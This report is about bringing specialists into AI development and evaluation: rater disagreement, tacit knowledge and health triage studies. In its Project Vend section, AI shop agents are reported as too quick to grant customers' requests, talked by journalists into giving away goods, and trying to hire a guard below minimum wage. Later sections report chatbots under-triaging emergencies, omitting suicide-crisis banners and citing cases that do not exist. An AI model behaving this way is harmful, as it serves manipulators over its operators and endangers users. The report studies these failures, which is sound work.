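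The people a system serves should take part when they know something that staff don't. A customer knows that he would never type a question about erectile dysfunction into an account he shares with his wife, but he may never have told a pharmacist this. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) suggests that non-experts are usually better suited to the beginning and end of development. At the beginning they can help decide what the system is for. At the end they can say whether they understand its answers, but they shouldn't have to judge whether a dose is correct.

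Participants must also be free to say no. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) offers developers a questionnaire on how participants can disagree, and whether they could refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities. A patient, for example, may find it hard to refuse a request from the clinic that treats her.

### When specialists disagree

Suppose two pharmacists grade a draft telling a customer that he can take ibuprofen for his back, and one passes it while the other fails it. The one who passed it may have made an error by overlooking the blood-pressure tablets on the customer's record. Or the instructions may not have said whether to assume that the customer had read the leaflet, so each pharmacist graded the draft on a different assumption. They may also differ in professional judgement if both saw the tablets and read the instructions the same way, but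 one accepts a few days of ibuprofen with a warning and the other wants the customer to see a doctor first.

The three causes need different remedies, and the grades alone do not show which one is responsible. The developer can deal with unclear instructions first. The raters in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) began with about 50 pilot samples, which exposed ambiguities and missing rules. After the researchers revised the guidelines, five people labelled each sample independently. All five gave different labels in only about 1 per cent of cases, and the researchers took this as evidence that the instructions were no longer the main problem. The evidence is not conclusive, because an instruction with two possible readings would split the raters into two groups.

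Whenever the developer rewrites an instruction, specialists should regrade the affected answers, including those they had agreed on, because two people can give the same grade even if they read the instruction differently.

A third specialist can review disputed cases to find errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which concerns false statements in medical answers, the adjudicators examined the disputed passage themselves before reading the comments of those who had flagged it. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) used an adjudicator who saw the same patient record, up to the same cutoff date, as the original raters. The adjudicator could side with either rater or give a new answer, then classified the disagreement, distinguishing between slips that would not change a clinical decision, conclusions that would lead to different care, and ambiguous questions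 or records.

The developer should correct the errors and count them for each rater. A rater who makes many mistakes may need more training, but if several raters make the same mistake, the problem is probably in the material.

Missing information causes some disagreements that look like differences of judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed physicians' grades of medical chatbot answers. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Adding the missing facts to test cases is therefore worthwhile, but it will not eliminate disagreement, because these factors explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation was particular to the individual case.

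The best evidence that specialists differ in their judgements comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models had given to invented mental-health messages. They trained together for 90 minutes, then independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Only about 27 per cent of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers. The rest came from disagreement between the raters and measurement error. Answers about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed, although the gap between suicide and the least disputed topic, ADHD, was only 0.14 points.

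Experts A and C applied different standards when scoring "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer stated the chatbot's limits. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, Expert C reported giving high marks only when the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

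An average of 3 would represent neither view. Jafari and colleagues describe three approaches to care, which put safety, engagement with the patient, or cultural context first. They conclude that more training or adjudication would not resolve such disputes, because one psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible approach.

That conclusion may be too strong. Both psychiatrists would almost certainly agree on whether an answer states that it comes from an AI, because that is a question of fact. Whether every answer must state this is a policy question, which someone can decide openly before grading starts. Splitting the criterion would stop a policy dispute from looking like a difference in quality, though it would not make the psychiatrists think alike.

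The study also has limits that make it harder to tell how much of the disagreement was principled. It had three raters, all trained in the United States, and none rated the same answer twice, so we don't know how consistent each rater was. The paper also describes its harm scores inconsistently, with the methods making 5 the best score on every factor and the results treating a high score as more harm. Expert C's average harm scores were above 4.7, which would mean C thought nearly all the answers were safe by the first description, or very dangerous by the second. This inconsistency casts doubt on the picture of C as consistently the strictest rater, but doesn't affect the evidence about boundaries.

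When a difference of judgement remains, the developer has several reasonable options:

- It can choose one policy, name the person who chose it and publish the reasons. A crisis line might follow the specialists whose approach matches its own.
- It can look for an answer that both sides accept, such as one that gives practical help and also says that it comes from an AI.
- It can keep that kind of question away from the system and send it to a person.

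Jafari and colleagues recommend asking specialists to state their approach before they begin, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for more caution in use. They also want developers to check agreement separately for each criterion, since ratings on some criteria may be safe to average. If one pharmacist in five explains exactly how an answer could kill someone, the developer should investigate her explanation rather than accept the majority vote.

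### OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI published the results of its work with the 170 clinicians on conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The company first wrote "taxonomies", detailed guides to good and bad answers in each area. Outside experts reviewed the guides, and the company then used them to train the model and track its performance. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately rated more than 1,800 answers from the new GPT-5 and earlier models.

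| Area | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Answers that met OpenAI's guides in automated tests, previous and new GPT-5 | Estimated fall in answers short of the guides in recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% and 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% and 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% and 97% | About 80% |

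The headline claim of a 65 to 80 per cent reduction comes from the last column, which measures compliance with OpenAI's own guides. Since the company trained the model on those guides, the clinicians' ratings are a better check. They show smaller gains, but against GPT-4o, an older model, so the columns are not directly comparable. The clinicians' figures are also relative, so a 52 per cent fall could mean going from 40 bad answers in a hundred to 19, or from 4 to 2. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so neither the tests nor the clinicians' ratings give the error rate in ordinary use.

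Clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. How good that is depends on how many answers they marked as undesirable. If each had marked one answer in five as undesirable at random, they would have agreed 68 per cent of the time. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the figure, but the post does not separate disagreements caused by errors from those caused by differences of judgement. None of these results shows whether fewer users came to harm.

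Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* reported on an essay in which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued that the company was not doing enough. Experts cited by Gizmodo thought GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns in long conversations. In October, OpenAI had claimed more than 95 per cent reliability in long conversations.

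OpenAI returned to the problem in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). ChatGPT can now carry short notes about serious safety concerns from one conversation to another, and clinicians helped decide when it should create them and how long it should consider them. In difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50 per cent. The earlier system therefore gave safe responses in at most two-thirds of those cases, whether the 50 per cent is a relative increase or percentage points. These tests were probably harder than October's, so both results may be right. Together they show how much a reliability figure depends on who picks the test conversations.

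By August 2026 the number of mental-health experts had passed 260, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). OpenAI and the association also plan to bring together teenagers and families, who can describe uses of ChatGPT that clinicians never see.

### Whether a developer's own panel can scrutinise it

A developer that chooses its own panel also sets the questions and decides what to publish. It can then announce that 170 clinicians were involved without revealing what any of them objected to. *The Right to AI* (2025) uses the term "participation-washing" for inviting people to take part without giving them real power over decisions or following up on what they say. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) counted 16 organisations that encourage participation partly because it increases public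 understanding and trust, and a company might want that trust without giving participants real power. According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025), OpenAI's safety teams consult clinicians but are "structurally outgunned" by teams whose success depends on engagement.

This objection is mostly right about a panel's approval, but it applies much less to the panel's criticisms. A developer has reason to choose friendly specialists, so their approval is weak evidence that the product is safe, and a reviewer should give it little weight. But if friendly specialists find a serious fault, it is probably real, and the developer should add it to the hazard list at once.

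Several changes would make the approval worth more. A professional body or the deployer could choose some of the members, and the developer could let members publish their objections. The developer should also disclose gaps in expertise and changes in members' positions. Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, pointed out that the council had no suicide prevention expert, though OpenAI's wider network includes some. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists Sara Johansen of Stanford among the council's original eight members. By August 2026 she was OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy. The move may well have given her more influence over the product, but she can no longer serve as an outside check on it.

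A reviewer with only an hour can ask the developer what the panel changed and what advice the company rejected. OpenAI can answer the first question, because it credits council members with shaping the messages that parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. Its October announcements do not mention any rejected advice.

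## Drawing out what specialists know but do not write down

A pharmacist on a developer's panel may answer every question and still leave out the most useful things she knows. Some seem too obvious to mention. Others are tacit knowledge, which is what competent practitioners know how to do or notice but have not put into words. If the developer never obtains this knowledge, it will be missing from both the hazard list and the tests, and no one will be able to tell from either that it is missing.

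### Polanyi and Collins

Michael Polanyi based *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how they do it. Polanyi added that the police could still get a likeness from a witness by offering a large collection of noses, mouths and chins to choose from. Developers can use the same method. A pharmacist who can't list the signs of a bad answer may easily sort 20 answers into good and bad piles, and the developer can then look for what the bad ones share.

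The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it stays unspoken.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so. People may keep it secret, assume that everyone has it, or not realise that a newcomer needs it. For example, a pharmacist may never mention that the surgery next door sends all its prescriptions at five o'clock. An interviewer can uncover this kind of knowledge by happening to ask the right question. Watching is often quicker, because an observer who sees the five o'clock rush will ask about it.

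Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body and the senses, like a cyclist's balance. A pharmacist, for example, may notice when picking up a box that it is too light. Asking people about such a skill reveals little. Watching them shows when they use it and what it achieves, but others can learn it only through practice. A developer seldom needs to acquire the skill, but does need to know that it exists and what information it depends on, because software that never handles the box can't detect its weight.

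Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it. Collins contrasts balancing on a bicycle with riding one in traffic, which depends on local understandings between cyclists and drivers. In a pharmacy, it includes sensing that a customer who lingers by the cough sweets is waiting for the shop to empty. Developers can gather some examples by asking specialists and more by watching them work, but Collins argues that people acquire this kind of knowledge only by taking part in the community's life. Developers therefore need continuing help from people who still work in the sector.

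### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

AI developers struggled to capture tacit knowledge in the 1980s, when they built expert systems. These programs reasoned with hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which "knowledge engineers" wrote after interviewing practitioners. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, had already called acquiring this knowledge a bottleneck. The interviews were slow. An expert might state a textbook rule, then reject the program's conclusion in a real case because of an exception they had not mentioned. Each exception needed a new rule, which could interfere with old ones.

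Language models learn from text, so their developers don't have to write the rules. That largely removes the bottleneck for knowledge that people have written down. For unwritten knowledge, developers now need specialists more to decide what to test than to build the system. This is an easier job, because a test case only requires someone to recognise the right response to a situation, without having to state the rule that produces it.

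### Interviews, observation and near misses

The critical decision method came out of research on fire commanders by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues in the 1980s. The interviewer asks about one real incident instead of asking how the person usually works:

1. The practitioner chooses an incident in which their own judgement changed what happened, preferably one that a less experienced colleague would have handled badly.
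2. They tell the story without interruption. The interviewer then builds a timeline with them and looks for gaps.
3. At each point where the practitioner could have acted differently, the interviewer asks what they noticed, what they expected to happen next and which options they dismissed.
4. The interviewer changes one fact at a time and asks, "What if?"

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method in the early 1990s with nurses who cared for premature babies. The interviews drew out the specific signs of illness behind what the nurses had described as intuition. Some of these signs were not in the medical literature of the time.

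People's accounts of their own decisions can also be wrong. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the right. None of them mentioned its position when they explained their choice. An interviewer should therefore treat a specialist's explanation as a guess, and give more weight to how the specialist's answers change when the facts of a case change.

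Thinking aloud avoids some problems of memory because the practitioner talks while doing the task. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon advised asking people to voice their thoughts without explaining them, since explaining can change how someone does the task. The method suits desk work, such as checking drafts, but a pharmacist can't use it in front of a customer. Experts also tend to fall silent at the steps they do most fluently, so the interviewer should note each silence and ask about it afterwards.

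In shadowing, an observer follows someone through whole shifts and writes down every workaround, handwritten reminder and question from a colleague. Staff may follow the rules more closely until they get used to being watched, so later days are usually more informative than the first. Shadowing is also useful after an AI system is introduced, as it was with clinicians in Kenya, whose trial is discussed later in this report.

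A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. NASA has collected confidential reports of them from pilots and other aviation staff since 1976. A pharmacy could ask staff at the end of each shift what nearly went wrong and who caught it. Knowing who caught the problem may reveal a safeguard that no written procedure mentions and that the new system might remove. The number of reports is a poor guide to danger, because a pharmacy with many reports may have more candid staff.

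### From a hunch to a test case

Suppose the maker of the pharmacy assistant interviews a pharmacist called Ruth. Ruth remembers a customer who wrote to ask which mouthwash she could use with her tablets. Ruth phoned the customer instead of writing back. When asked why, Ruth says only that "it didn't feel like a mouthwash question".

The interviewer asks Ruth to go through the case minute by minute. She had opened the customer's record before she finished reading the message. The interviewer asks what she saw there and what she looked at next. She saw methotrexate for arthritis, which this customer should take once a week. Then she checked the date of the last collection, because the message ended by asking when the next packet would be ready. The customer had collected a four-week supply six days earlier. Ruth can now explain her hunch. A sore mouth can be a sign of too much methotrexate,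 and a customer who runs out early may be taking a weekly dose every day.

The interviewer then changes the facts, and each answer becomes a test case:

| Change | What Ruth would do | What the assistant must do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Phone at once | Alert the pharmacist urgently and recommend no mouthwash |
| The customer does not ask for another packet | Phone at once, because the sore mouth is enough | The same |
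| The customer asks for another packet but has no sore mouth | Phone before preparing it | Alert the pharmacist urgently |
| The customer takes only a hay-fever tablet | Suggest a mouthwash | Draft an ordinary answer without an alert |

The fourth test is needed because an assistant that raised an alarm about every message would pass the first three. Two pharmacists from other shops should also decide the four cases without seeing Ruth's answers, because a hunch can be wrong.

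The interview also revealed a new hazard, which is that a customer could take a weekly medicine every day. Ruth relied on the collection date, so the design needs to give the assistant that date too.

### Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes each year, but had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 MIT Technology Review article. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose reply could take up to ten weeks. Google's AI system could, in principle, give a result in less than ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90 per cent.

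*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when 11 Thai clinics used a deep learning system. The researchers visited the clinics regularly over eight months, watching nurses carry out screenings and interviewing them (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). A study of the system's accuracy ran at the same time, and the patients in it were under medical supervision.

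The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject anything below a certain standard, but the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing images. The system also had to upload each image, over slow internet connections at several clinics. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in its first two hours.

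Most of this was relational knowledge. The nurses knew what their rooms and connections were like and would have told anyone who asked. An engineer who had only handled good scans might not have thought to ask about the light, but a visitor would probably have noticed it in one busy morning.

The nurses' judgement of the images was harder to put into words. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one nurse told Beede and colleagues. She might have failed a written test on the grades of the disease, yet some nurses already used this kind of judgement to decide what was urgent. They emailed normal-looking images to the ophthalmologist in batches and sent worrying ones by instant message in the hope of a quicker reply. Nurses could not use this judgement when every rejected image was referred automatically.

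The researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The tool also helped nurses by quickly confirming positive results, and some nurses hoped it would persuade doctors who dismissed their readings.

The system continued to read images well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients in Thailand's national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7 per cent accurate for sight-threatening disease, and retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to visit a clinic.

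### Project Vend

Shopkeeping also depends on habits that people rarely write down. In spring 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, to let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs restocked it.

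Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become a craze in the office, at a loss. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero that staff could get free from a fridge beside the shop, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers.

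The agent lacked a shopkeeper's habit of checking the cost before naming a price. Hardly any of its mistakes were due to missing facts about retail, and Claude could certainly have written a sound paragraph on why a shop should not sell below cost. When an employee questioned the staff discount, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant customers' requests, so a lack of tacit knowledge may be only part of the explanation.

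Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer Claude models and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. The developers also made it follow a procedure for new requests, which required it to research the price and delivery time before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counted the procedure among its most effective changes and concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from past mistakes. The developers had, in effect, written down some of the shopkeeper's relational knowledge.

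They also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. It used the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. A developer who asks a second copy of a model to act as an experienced practitioner can expect a similar result.

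It is hard to say how much each change helped, because the models, tools and instructions all changed and the staff grew tired of haggling. The agents were also still easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeping agent tried to hire the person who reported it as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco, shop run by artificial intelligence* reports that when the agent ran a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

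Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in 2026. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a shop where its agent Luna handles hiring, stock and prices while human attendants serve customers. The headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) names one of Luna's mistakes. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, but they said the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs account that Willison (2026) quotes.

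These stories circulate because they are funny, and we can't tell from them what share of the orders were sensible. But the eggs are a good example of how easy the missing knowledge can be to get. A new barista would notice within minutes that there is no stove, while an agent that has never been in the kitchen needs someone to tell it. The baristas eventually put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". If they added dates and a note of who noticed each mistake, the shelf would be a decent near-miss register.

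### Whether written examinations can measure tacit knowledge

Once specialists have put their knowledge into words, a developer usually turns it into a written test. Götting and colleagues attempted this for practical laboratory work in the Virology Capabilities Test (2025). Its questions cover methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, much of which scientists normally learn from each other. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the test's 279 questions, of which 172 need images. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on the text-only part.

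Leading models have beaten experts on several biology tests of this kind. This does not necessarily make the models better at practical work, because people who do that work for a living got about four in five questions wrong. The questions may be so specialised that an expert in one area struggles with those from another, or the test may miss part of what makes these people competent.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models help beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from mid-2025. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks without human guidance. The assessors did not know who had used the models.

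The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the group without. The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

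The gap between the tests and the trial may exist because written questions can't test hands-on skill. An expert who writes a question uses the right terms and includes the relevant facts, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

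The trial may instead have been too small to detect a real benefit, given how few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the lower rates they saw, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so there may have been no benefit. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Newer models may help more.

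Results for the individual tasks fit the first reading less well than one might expect. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet 55.3 per cent of the internet group and 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded at it. The models struggled more with a task that called for exact technical specifications, often getting wrong details that people can and do write down. The trial is therefore good evidence that a high test score doesn't guarantee practical help, but rather weak evidence that tacit knowledge is the reason. A better experiment would give a third group of beginners an experienced scientist to watch and correct them. If that group did far better than the others, hands-on guidance would be the likely explanation.

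Medicine has a similar gap, though no manual skill is involved. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95 per cent accuracy in the laboratory, but less than 35 per cent when volunteers described similar cases in conversation. A column in the BMJ (2026) points to the doctor's skill in judging what to include and set aside. Whoever writes an examination case has already made many of those judgements, so the case can't test whether the candidate could have made them.

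Written tests still suit relational knowledge, which specialists can put into words once someone asks the right question. They can also rule a system out, because an assistant that fails Ruth's cases on paper is unlikely to do better with real customers. But Ruth's cases have the same weakness as the medical ones, because in three of the four the customer mentions her sore mouth without being asked. The developer should add a case in which the customer asks only for another packet, and the assistant passes if it asks how she has been taking her tablets and whether she feels unwell.

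## Failure modes that belong to a sector and how to find them

When an assistant recommends a mouthwash to Ruth's methotrexate customer, only someone who knows pharmacy can see the mistake. The assistant has made nothing up, and its answer would probably pass a general test of language models. A developer can look for such failures by reasoning from how the system is used to the hazards that could result, as described earlier. The developer can also work out what caused failures that have already happened or that someone can provoke.

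The cause of a failure determines which test will expose it. Suppose an assistant gives two bad answers about asthma, one because its training data contained few severe attacks, and the other because it lost track of an attack the customer had described forty messages earlier. A larger set of single questions might expose the first failure, but it could not expose the second, which occurs only in long conversations.

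### Errors concentrated in rare, severe cases

A model learns most about the situations most common in its training data, and in most sectors emergencies are a small part of that data. Failures on emergencies also barely lower an average score. If one message in 200 is an emergency, an assistant that mishandles every emergency but gets everything else right still scores 99.5 per cent. Testers will see the problem only if they score severe cases separately and have enough of them to give a meaningful rate.

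They also need different kinds of severe case, because a model may recognise a textbook stroke but miss an illness whose main danger is that it is getting worse. A study of ChatGPT Health found this pattern, and the debate that followed is a good guide to how much such a test can prove.

### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can read a user's medical records, on 7 January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says that more than 260 physicians gave feedback on the models' answers over 600,000 times and helped shape how urgently ChatGPT Health encourages people to see a clinician. OpenAI also evaluated the model with HealthBench, which grades answers against criteria written by physicians. The company described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

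Two days after ChatGPT Health launched, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it judged urgency, or triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 scenarios from 21 clinical areas. Clinicians wrote two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with findings such as laboratory results, which made 60 cases. Three physicians set the right level of urgency for each case. The researchers ran every case under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient repeated a friend's mistaken opinion of the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as poor insurance.

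Half of the cases had a single right answer:

| Right advice | Cases | Responses | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6%, all not urgent enough |

The error rate for non-urgent cases was 64.8 per cent. Some secondary reports put it at 35 per cent, partly because the paper's abstract mentions failures and then gives the percentages of correct answers. Most of these errors sent people to an appointment they didn't need, and none sent anyone to an emergency department.

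The 52 per cent for emergencies comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours for a doctor in 28 of the 32 responses about asthma and 5 of the 32 about ketoacidosis. In its explanations for the asthma case, it identified raised carbon dioxide as an early warning but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

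ChatGPT Health did much better on textbook emergencies, sending the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Adding these to the other 64 responses would lower the rate of missed emergencies from 52 to 17 per cent. Neither figure measures how often the product misses emergencies in actual use, because that depends on which emergencies its users have.

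A reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* made much the same point, and added that the 16 conditions rarely changed the answer, so the 960 tests were not truly separate. Race and sex had no significant effect, although the data were too limited to rule one out. A friend's opinion had a clearer effect on borderline cases, where the share of changed recommendations rose from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent. According to the abstract, most changes were towards less urgent care, but the majority was narrow, at 21 out of 40.

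Each scenario had two versions, one with test results and one without. In non-urgent cases, ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice in 95.3 per cent of responses when the results were missing, compared with 34.4 per cent when they were included. The version without results is closer to home use, because few people at home have them.

The most worrying failure involved a banner that gives the number of a suicide crisis line. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought of a way to end his life. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues then wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts, for a total of seven, each in two versions. The banner appeared for only 4 of these 14 cases, and it appeared more reliably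 for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did.

OpenAI objected to the format of the test. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026), the company also said that users and the chatbot often ask follow-up questions that can change the assessment. The test did not allow this, because each prompt required the system to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask something first. One of the journal's reviewers had suggested letting the model answer freely and sorting the answers afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letters and listed the format as a limitation. They argue that clear, complete cases are an easier test than real messages from patients.

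Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much the format mattered. They took the 60 published cases, without the variations in race and so on, and ran them through six leading models in four formats. An independent physician checked that the versions in patients' language kept the same facts and urgency. On the four emergency cases, the rate of under-triage, meaning advice that is not urgent enough, changed a great deal:

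| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, an explanation and a confidence score | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| A patient's | Free text | 50.0% |
| A patient's | One letter only | 20.8% |

Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to be seen that day, and most answers to these cases added conditions, such as going to the emergency department if a home blood test was high. Two AI graders had to reduce each of these plans to a single letter, and chose the one for "24 to 48 hours". In a smaller experiment with different cases, the format had the opposite effect. Three of five models recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all of their free-text answers, but in at most 24 per cent of their forced-choice answers.

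So 52 per cent is not a stable property of current models. This gives OpenAI only limited reassurance, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models through a programming interface and not ChatGPT Health, which has its own instructions. They also could not separate changes in the advice from changes in how the graders scored it. The asthma case remains unsettled. Without test results, the models gave answers below the emergency level in most runs of every format. Three physicians had agreed that the case was an emergency, but the physician who audited the grading did not think it had to be one. A larger panel would have to decide who is right.

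This doesn't weaken the finding about the banner, because both versions of the case had the same format and differed only in a set of irrelevant blood tests.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the missing experiment is a conversation in which testers script the patient's answers, so that the model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. A developer could build a similar test for its own sector fairly cheaply.

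Newer models seem to do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7 per cent of all cases and 8 per cent of high-risk ones, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3 and 22 per cent. Part of the gap between each model's overall and high-risk rates is unavoidable, because a patient who needs no care cannot be under-triaged. The mix of cases also affects overall scores. The six models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* were right 89 per cent of the time, but half of the cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that always recommended it would have scored 50 per cent.

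OpenAI has also changed the product. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that physicians found that the company's newer model missed fewer warning signs and referrals in its answers than older models or other physicians did. OpenAI opened the health feature to adults in the United States in July, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that physicians had "extensively tested" it before release. These are the company's own evaluations. An outside team could check whether the faults remain by repeating the January cases, including the ones about suicide.

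### Output that breaks a professional convention

When a lawyer cites a case, the judge assumes that the case exists and supports the point. A language model learns from its training data what citations look like, and it can produce a perfectly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. The output looks professional, so people outside the profession, and busy people inside it, tend to accept it. To find this failure, a tester has to look up every citation and read the source to see whether it supports the claim.

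A tool that searches a legal database before it answers seldom invents a case, but it may still misdescribe a real one. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put just over 200 legal questions to research tools in 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17 per cent of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4 without a database. Some suppliers had advertised their tools as free, or nearly free, of hallucinations.

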